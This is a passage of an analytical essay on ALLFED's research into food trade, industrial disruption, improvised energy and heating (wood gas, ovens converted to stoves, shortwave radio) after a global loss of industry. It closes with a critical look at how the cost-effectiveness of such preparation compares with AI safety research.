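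A year-long outage also covers at least one planting season and one harvest, so there may be less food to deliver even where trucks are running again. The German scenario assumes a loss of all power, while the American one assumes a loss of 60%. Jehn thinks the German scenario would look like the pessimistic American run, or possibly end in the collapse of society.

### Digital fragility

A warehouse with a paper ledger can keep working without the internet, but one that depends on software may not. Herwix, Tieman and colleagues (2023) studied this difference in an ALLFED preprint, *What Happens When the Machines Stop?* They ran two system-dynamics experiments that varied how digital a society was and subjected its food system to two extreme, prolonged blackouts. More digital societies did worse, an effect the researchers describe as strong and significant. They call the underlying danger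 "digital fragility".

Statistical significance means less in a simulation than in a field study, because modellers can run a simulation as often as they like, and with enough runs even a small difference becomes significant. The size of the effect depends on how heavily the modellers assumed food supply relies on computers. Four of the five authors also worked on the American model, which came out a year later and uses the same method, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

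Digital failures could plausibly stop food from moving. *Replacing humans with machines is leaving truckloads of food stranded and unusable* (Alzuhair, 2026) argues that food now moves through British supply chains because databases and automated approval systems recognise it, and that good food can sit unused when those systems fail to approve a load. The article is an opinion piece by a doctoral candidate at a business school, but it describes ordinary working days, when the power is on and someone can phone the supplier. *When digital systems fail*, from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), also treats a wider failure as plausible and uses the term "digital pandemic" for an escalating breakdown of critical digital systems.

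Nobody has measured how quickly staff could go back to using paper. If a supermarket chain could do it in two days, its reliance on computers would be a minor problem in a year-long blackout. But if the people who knew the manual system retired ten years ago, that reliance could be decisive in the first weeks, when there is still food to distribute.

### Trade in staple crops

A country with a working food chain could still run short of food if it imports its grain. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, modelled the trade in wheat, rice, maize and soybeans, which supply about 60% of the world's calories. They represented this trade as a network of countries linked by the tonnes traded in 2022. They traced re-exported grain back to the country that grew it and left out the smaller flows, which hardly affected the results.

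They then reduced each country's exports by the same percentage as its yields, using the phase 2 losses from Moersdorf and colleagues. A country that loses 30% of its yield exports 30% less to every customer. An importer's loss is therefore an average of its suppliers' losses, weighted by how much it buys from each:

import loss = sum over suppliers of (share of imports × supplier's yield loss)

A country that buys 60% of its wheat from a supplier whose yield falls by 48%, and the rest from one whose yield falls by 25%, loses about 39% of its wheat imports.

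Import losses after a loss of industry are similar across countries because the big exporters all farm with a lot of fertilizer and machinery. They would all lose a good part of their harvest, so no importer could avoid losses through its choice of supplier. Jehn and colleagues say in their abstract that most countries would lose 25% to 50% of their food imports, though the losses they find for single crops are a little smaller. They compare the loss of industry with a loss of sunlight from 37 million tonnes of soot, a scenario taken from a simulated war between India and Pakistan.

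| Crop | Fall in imports after a loss of industry | Fall in imports after the loss of sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 20–30% in most countries, up to 40–60% in some African and European ones | very uneven, up to 100% in the United States, Norway and Mongolia |
| Rice | about 20–30% in most countries | 30–50% |
| Maize | similar around the world | most or all imports in nearly every Northern Hemisphere country |
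| Soybeans | roughly 20–40% in most countries | similar to wheat, but worse in Southeast Asia and Oceania |

The typical fall in wheat yields is about the same whether the catastrophe is a loss of industry or soot blocking sunlight, but soot would reduce trade far more because it harms the main exporters most. Most countries would lose 50% to 100% of their food imports. For example, if wheat yields fell by 40% in each of ten countries, every importer would lose 40% of its imports. If the only two exporters lost 90% and the other eight countries lost 27.5%, the average fall would still be 40%, but importers would lose 90%. Soot has roughly this second effect because cold does the most harm at high latitudes, where the United States, Canada, Russia and Ukraine grow their wheat. Australia would be the only major wheat exporter left. If both catastrophes happened together, many countries would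 lose 70% to 100% of their imports.

Jehn and colleagues also used an algorithm to sort countries into groups that trade heavily with each other. To measure how much each country's group changed, they calculated the Jaccard distance, which is the share of all countries in its old and new groups that appear in only one of them. Zero means the group is unchanged, and one means the two groups have no members in common. After a loss of industry, most wheat groups stayed much the same, but Britain, Ireland, Iran, Senegal and the Democratic Republic of Congo were grouped with entirely different countries. Their groups changed because existing trade links shrank by different amounts, which shifted the boundaries the algorithm drew. The model never adds a link, so the new groups don't mean that these countries found new suppliers.

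The treatment of exports is the weakest part of the model. Suppose a country harvests 100 tonnes, exports 40 and uses 60 at home. After a 45% loss it has 55 tonnes. The model cuts exports and domestic use by the same 45%, so the country exports 22 tonnes and keeps 33. A government that wanted its usual 60 tonnes would export nothing. Jehn and colleagues expect many countries to ban exports, and they regard their results as the minimum disruption. That is probably right, except for countries that use much of their crop as animal feed. If half of the 60 tonnes had been feed, the country could slaughter its livestock, feed its people on 30 tonnes and export 25, three more than in the model.

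Governments have not usually been so willing to keep exporting. India, whose rice exports help keep the model's rice trade stable in both catastrophes, banned exports of most white rice in July 2023 to hold down prices at home. A few such bans could badly damage trade. When Jehn and colleagues removed the busiest exporters from the network one by one, the network collapsed once 10% to 20% of them were gone.

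At the other extreme, some models assume that markets keep working. *End time economics* (Jehn, 2026) describes a 2022 study in which Hochman and colleagues modeled a smaller war, between India and Pakistan. Food prices jump but soon come down because farmers switch from livestock and vegetables to staples, and the world's calories fall by only 10% to 12%. The model leaves out bomb damage and assumes that trade continues as usual.

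Neither approach accounts for ships that have no fuel. In the network model, a loss of industry reduces the grain available for export but leaves every port, truck and freighter working. In a real loss of industry, a supplier might have grain to sell but no way to send it to the importer. Jehn and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that a loss of industry could be worse than the loss of sunlight once transport is included. Their ranking of the two catastrophes therefore applies only to the effect of smaller harvests.

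### Damage that spreads through industry

Losses also spread between factories through supply chains. A car plant stops if one part is missing, and that part may come from a single town. Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger (2024) estimate the effect of such losses after a war between the United States and Russia in *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War*. ALLFED lists the preprint among its 2025 papers.

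The researchers used plausible target lists to estimate that the explosions would destroy about 3% of the world's industry. They then compared the share of industry knocked out in past disasters, from major hurricanes to the Second World War, with the resulting fall in output. Extending that relationship to the nuclear case gives a fall of about 25% in world industrial output, about eight times the share destroyed.

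The 3% depends on the target lists, but the multiplier is less certain. Some of the data points behind it come from other models rather than real events. A region hit by a hurricane can also buy replacements from places the storm missed and get help from a working government. Both would be harder after a nuclear war, so 25% could be too low. But countries at war have often reorganised their factories faster than expected, and Germany and Japan recovered strongly after 1945.

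A 25% fall would be a terrible depression, but three-quarters of the world's industry would still be running and making some fertilizer and diesel. Blast damage alone would therefore not cause the loss of industry that the yield studies assume. That loss would probably also require pulses that disabled grids far from the targets. Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger say pulses could make the disruption even more severe, but that their effects on world industry remain poorly understood.

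## What could be prepared and what it would be worth

Much of the hunger in these models comes from fuel and power running out before crews can finish repairs, so ALLFED's researchers have looked for ways to run engines, heat homes and send messages using things people already own. They have built and tested a few of these substitutes, but have only estimated by calculation how many people the substitutes could serve and how soon.

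### Running engines on wood

Wood heated with too little air to burn fully gives off carbon monoxide, hydrogen and methane, a mixture that can power a petrol engine. Sweden, cut off from oil in the Second World War, fitted gas-making stoves called gasifiers to about 70,000 vehicles in roughly two years. According to *Wood Gasification* (Nelson, Turchin and Denkenberger, 2024), petrol engines could run on wood gas indefinitely after a loss of industry. Diesel engines would still need a little diesel to ignite the gas, but wood gas could extend diesel reserves by up to 290%, making them last almost four times as long. Tractors might then keep working well into phase 2, when the yield model assumes that they stop.

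In *Wood Gasification in Catastrophes*, Williams, Croft and colleagues (2025) tested part of this idea on a 2004 Ford Falcon. They jacked up the car, took off the rear wheels and connected one hub to a wood chipper, and later to a generator. The generator produced a steady 20 kilowatts, about what 16 average American homes use. Someone had to work the throttle by hand, and the frequency of the current varied by up to 3 hertz when the load changed, which could damage sensitive electronics.

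The chipper produced pieces small enough for a gasifier. In the test the researchers used for their energy calculation, the car burned 0.03 litres of petrol, or 0.96 megajoules, to chip 700 grams of dry wood. They assumed that the chips held 7 megajoules and that half of this, 3.5 megajoules, would end up in the gas. That is about 3.6 times the energy used for chipping, so roughly a quarter of the gas would be needed to chip more wood.

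That ratio depends on one small batch and leaves out the energy needed to fell, haul and dry the wood. But the researchers assumed only 10 megajoules per kilogram, whereas ALLFED's work on wood heating uses 19 for pine, which would nearly double the ratio. More importantly, the car ran on petrol throughout, and nobody turned the chips into gas. Sweden's wartime experience is good evidence that this step works, but it hasn't been tested in this setup. A proposal on Manifund, a website for funding projects, would convert an old hybrid car to wood gas and use it to drive a chipper.

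Williams and colleagues then calculated that powering the world's water and sanitation systems, which use about 4% of all electricity, would take 9.6 million cars generating power and another 3.5 million chipping wood. Using Nelson and colleagues' estimate that people could add 6.1 gigawatts of gasifier capacity a day, they expected the conversion to take about seven months, at some 63,000 cars a day. Relative to its population, Sweden converted vehicles about twice as fast, but it had working factories and electricity.

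People could not wait seven months for water. Treatment plants often have backup generators, but usually with enough fuel for only several days, and the generators wear out after about 3,000 hours, or four months, of continuous use. Wood gas could take over gradually if governments saved enough diesel to keep the pumps running in the meantime.

Wood chippers might run short, since the researchers estimate that the world has 3.2 million and the plan needs 3.5 million. They calculated the first figure, like several of their other supply figures, by dividing annual sales by a typical price and multiplying by a typical lifetime, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. People could make more chippers, and ALLFED (2024) describes a pedal-powered prototype, though Williams and colleagues think it suits only thin branches. Engine oil already in warehouses and in transit would last three to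 five months, and draining it from unused cars could add 20 to 28 months.

### An oven that burns wood

Homes that rely on electricity or piped gas would have no heating. In *Be clever or be cold*, Jose, Raxworthy and colleagues describe turning a used electric oven into a wood stove using tin snips, pliers, screwdrivers, a hammer and nails. They stripped off the outer panels and insulation, replaced the door's inner glass with sheet metal, and made a double-walled chimney from scrap corrugated iron.

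The researchers' first two fires sent much of the heat up the chimney, where the gas reached almost 400°C. Sealing the gaps slowed the third fire, which burned 1.48 kilograms of pine in about two hours. They measured 22% of the heat leaving through the chimney and assumed that another 10% escaped as soot and unburned gas. The remaining 68% heated the room at an average of 2.6 kilowatts. ALLFED had earlier announced 5.4 kilowatts, which matches the same calculation if all 3.05 kilograms in the oven had burned.

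This is slightly more than a large plug-in heater provides. An American house in a cold climate can need over 30 kilowatts of heat, so a family would have to live in one room or share a house with other families. Running the stove day and night would take about 17 kilograms of wood a day.

Converting the oven into a heater took the team ten days, including the search for tools and materials. In the published version, *Repurposed Ovens for Space Heating Following Global Catastrophic Infrastructure Loss* (2025), Jose and colleagues expect that people who already have the tools and materials could do it in under a day. They also think the world has enough ovens, tools and fuel if countries cooperate. But ovens are unevenly distributed. About 85% of European households have one, compared with 47% in mainland China and 36% in South Korea. The team tested one oven in a fire laboratory and recommended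 more research on indoor smoke. I would want carbon monoxide readings from an ordinary living room before printing the instructions.

### Plans that nobody has built

*Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016), the broadest of these studies, considered water, sanitation, shelter, health and transport. It concluded that nearly everyone's needs could be met in the short and medium term. People who depend on insulin or dialysis would be obvious exceptions. The researchers also found that Cole and colleagues' plan to move people to the food by sailing ship would be possible even in the worst case.

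Denkenberger and colleagues later listed the instructions people would need. These included how to fill cleaned bathtubs while water towers still supplied pressure, how to treat the water by adding bleach, boiling it or pasteurising it in sunlight, and how to adapt cars for horses or cattle to pull. The researchers wanted to test the instructions on untrained people before a disaster.

The same team proposed a backup shortwave radio network to get instructions to people. Shortwave signals can cross oceans without cables or satellites. The network would have ten large two-way stations and 4,000 receivers, each with backup power and a connection to a laptop and printer. Operators would keep the equipment unplugged to protect it from an electromagnetic pulse. The researchers put the cost at $5 million and estimated that 80% of the world's people would live within 40 kilometres of a receiver,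 about a day's travel without a motor vehicle.

That is roughly 1.5 million people per receiver. Messengers would have to carry printed sheets the rest of the way on foot, by bicycle or on horseback, and people would have to believe what they read. Still, the world may already have about 1.5 million amateur shortwave stations, which the estimate leaves out.

Protecting workers in a pandemic could prevent the loss of industry altogether. ALLFED's 2024 plan for vital industries would give essential workers priority for protective equipment and prepare some of them to live apart from everyone else. In work that ALLFED summarised in 2025, James Mulhall and colleagues simulated supply and demand for highly protective equipment and interviewed experts about how ready each sector was.

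Another team studied whether countries could clean workplace air by repurposing panel filters and the baghouse filters that catch dust at coal plants. Some countries could meet their needs within a year. But a fast-spreading disease could keep workers at home long before then, so the researchers concluded that responding to one would also require other methods, such as ultraviolet light or glycol vapour, which can inactivate airborne germs.

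### Putting a value on preparation

Protecting the grid would be better than improvising after it fails, but it would cost far more. Denkenberger and colleagues cite about $20 billion for protecting the American grid against electromagnetic pulses and solar storms, and scale this up to around $100 billion for the world. Protection against cyberattacks would cost extra. The American figure is a rough guide at best, because it comes from 2014 congressional testimony by Peter Pry, who campaigned for such protection.

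The package of radios, tested instructions and government plans proposed by ALLFED's researchers would cost about $30 million to $50 million. To judge whether it would be worth the money, they compared it with research on making artificial general intelligence safe, which many people who study threats to humanity's survival consider the top priority. They measured both by their effect on humanity's long-term potential, meaning the value of everything people might achieve over thousands or millions of years.

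For a global loss of industry, the core of the calculation is:

value per dollar = yearly chance × years the preparation lasts × potential lost × share of that loss averted ÷ cost

Nobody knows these inputs precisely, so the researchers gave each one a range. In their Monte Carlo model, a computer drew a value from each range, calculated the result and repeated this up to 32,000 times. They ran two versions. Model 1 used mostly Denkenberger's inputs and a poll of the audience at a 2018 conference of Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Model 2 used the inputs of Anders Sandberg, a co-author then at Oxford. The table gives the average inputs, with their product in the last row.

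| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a global loss of industry | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Years the preparation lasts | 25 | 20 |
| Long-term potential lost | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss averted | 40% | 3% |
| Cost | $30 million | $50 million |
| Share of potential saved per dollar | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.6 × 10⁻¹³ |

Sandberg's inputs imply a 1.8% chance of a global loss of electricity and industry over 20 years. Such an event would reduce humanity's potential by 7%, so the expected reduction is about 0.13%. Spending $50 million on preparation would avert 3% of that reduction, or roughly 0.004% of humanity's potential.

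Model 1 estimates about 200 times as much benefit per dollar as model 2. The largest reason is the difference in the share of the harm that preparation would avert, which accounts for a factor of 13. The full models also include losses of a tenth of the world's industry, which matter a lot in model 1 but little in model 2.

The same inputs give a rough value for grid protection. Even if spending $100 billion on it prevented every global loss for 20 years, it would avert about 33 times as much harm as Sandberg's package at 2,000 times the cost, or about one-sixtieth as much harm per dollar. But it would also spare people the catastrophe itself, a benefit barely included in this measure.

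### Preparation against AI safety

The researchers compared preparation with additional AI safety research, assuming that $3 billion had already been spent on AI safety research. Each cell below gives the model's estimated probability that preparation is more cost-effective, followed by the ratio of preparation's average value to that of AI safety research.

| Dollar spent on preparation | Model 1 | Model 2 |
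|---|---|---|
| The next dollar, as of 2021 | over 99%; 5,000 times | 99%; 20 times |
| The average dollar of the package | 95%; 100 times | 76%; 0.2 times |
| The last dollar of the package | 88%; 20 times | 50%; 0.05 times |

In Model 2's middle row, preparation probably does more good than AI safety, yet it is worth only a fifth as much on average. For example, suppose preparation always yields 1 unit of good, while AI safety yields 0.1 three times in four and 20 one time in four. Preparation does better 75% of the time, but AI safety yields about five times as much on average. Denkenberger and colleagues think the confidence figures are more robust than the ratios. But a donor who wants to do the most expected good should care about the ratios, and on Sandberg's inputs they favour AI safety for most of the package.

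The 99% results concern only the next dollar, and they depend heavily on how little had been spent. Both models assume that the value of another dollar is inversely proportional to the total spent so far. The researchers counted less than $100,000 of direct spending by 2021, which makes the next dollar worth about 300 times as much as the 30 millionth. If $1 million has been spent by now, the next dollar is worth a tenth of what it was then, and model 2's advantage shrinks from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

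The researchers tested the result by setting inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges. They had to change seven inputs in model 1 and four in model 2 before AI safety became the better use of the next dollar. They call the case for investing a significant amount "quite robust". The test does not support funding the whole package, though, because at that level of spending AI safety is already the better use of money in model 2 without any changes. The test also uses only ranges that the researchers chose themselves.

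Some of those ranges are based on little evidence. The poll's respondents had just heard a presentation on the subject. Half of them chose the top bracket for the harm, 10% to 100%, and each of those answers was entered in the model as 30%. Two of the four authors worked at ALLFED, which would probably do some of the recommended work. Sandberg, who did not work there, supplied much less favourable numbers.

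The world has also never had a global industrial collapse from which to estimate the chance of recovery. The researchers suggest that survivors might not rebuild because they would lack easily reached fossil fuels, a stable climate or technical knowledge. A reader of their draft on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether the estimates of harm were based on these reasons, and Ross Tieman, one of the authors, replied that the numbers came from the poll. The same reader suggested that a catastrophe might make people work harder to prevent the next one. Tieman answered that small groups struggling to survive could hardly coordinate across the world.

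Another reader called the draft's claim of 99% to 100% confidence "crazy" as a statement of belief. Denkenberger and colleagues agreed to present the figure as a result of the model, and acknowledged that doubts about the model would probably lower it. They also wrote that AI safety was the more important cause and deserved more money in total.

Model 1's yearly chance of 0.3% rests partly on extreme solar storms, and ALLFED's later research weakens that part of the estimate. In 2024, ALLFED researchers studying overheating transformers found that a severe storm might cut off power to up to 1% of people in Europe and North America. They considered a global catastrophe from this cause very unlikely.

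The comparison's assumptions about AI are even more out of date. In 2021 the researchers described existing AI as generally able to do only one specific task, such as playing *Jeopardy!* By late 2026, general-purpose systems do skilled work in many fields. If artificial general intelligence is closer than the model assumed, safety research is more urgent, and preparation has fewer years to be useful before AI transforms the world for better or worse. Cutting Sandberg's 20 years to five would divide the value of preparation by four. If $1 million had also already been spent, as supposed above, the next dollar spent on preparation would be worth half as much as a dollar spent on AI safety in model 2, but still more than 100 times as much in model 1.

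More spending on AI safety strengthens the case for preparing for a loss of industry, because it reduces the value of each further dollar spent there. A total of $6 billion instead of $3 billion would halve that value. More capable AI also makes large cyberattacks more likely, which raises the value of preparing for them. On balance, the changes since 2021 probably favour AI safety, because spending would have to grow many times over to offset a much shorter timetable for AI. A few million dollars for radios and tested instructions could still be worthwhile, but the claim of 99% confidence is out of date.

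### ALLFED's funding

ALLFED has had trouble raising even small sums. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund, had provided most of ALLFED's money for years, but in 2024 it gave about one-eighth of its average over the previous three years. ALLFED cut staff in June 2025 as it halved its budget. That November it offered to match donations one for one up to a total of $20,000, which it called its largest such offer ever. The radio network alone would cost $5 million.
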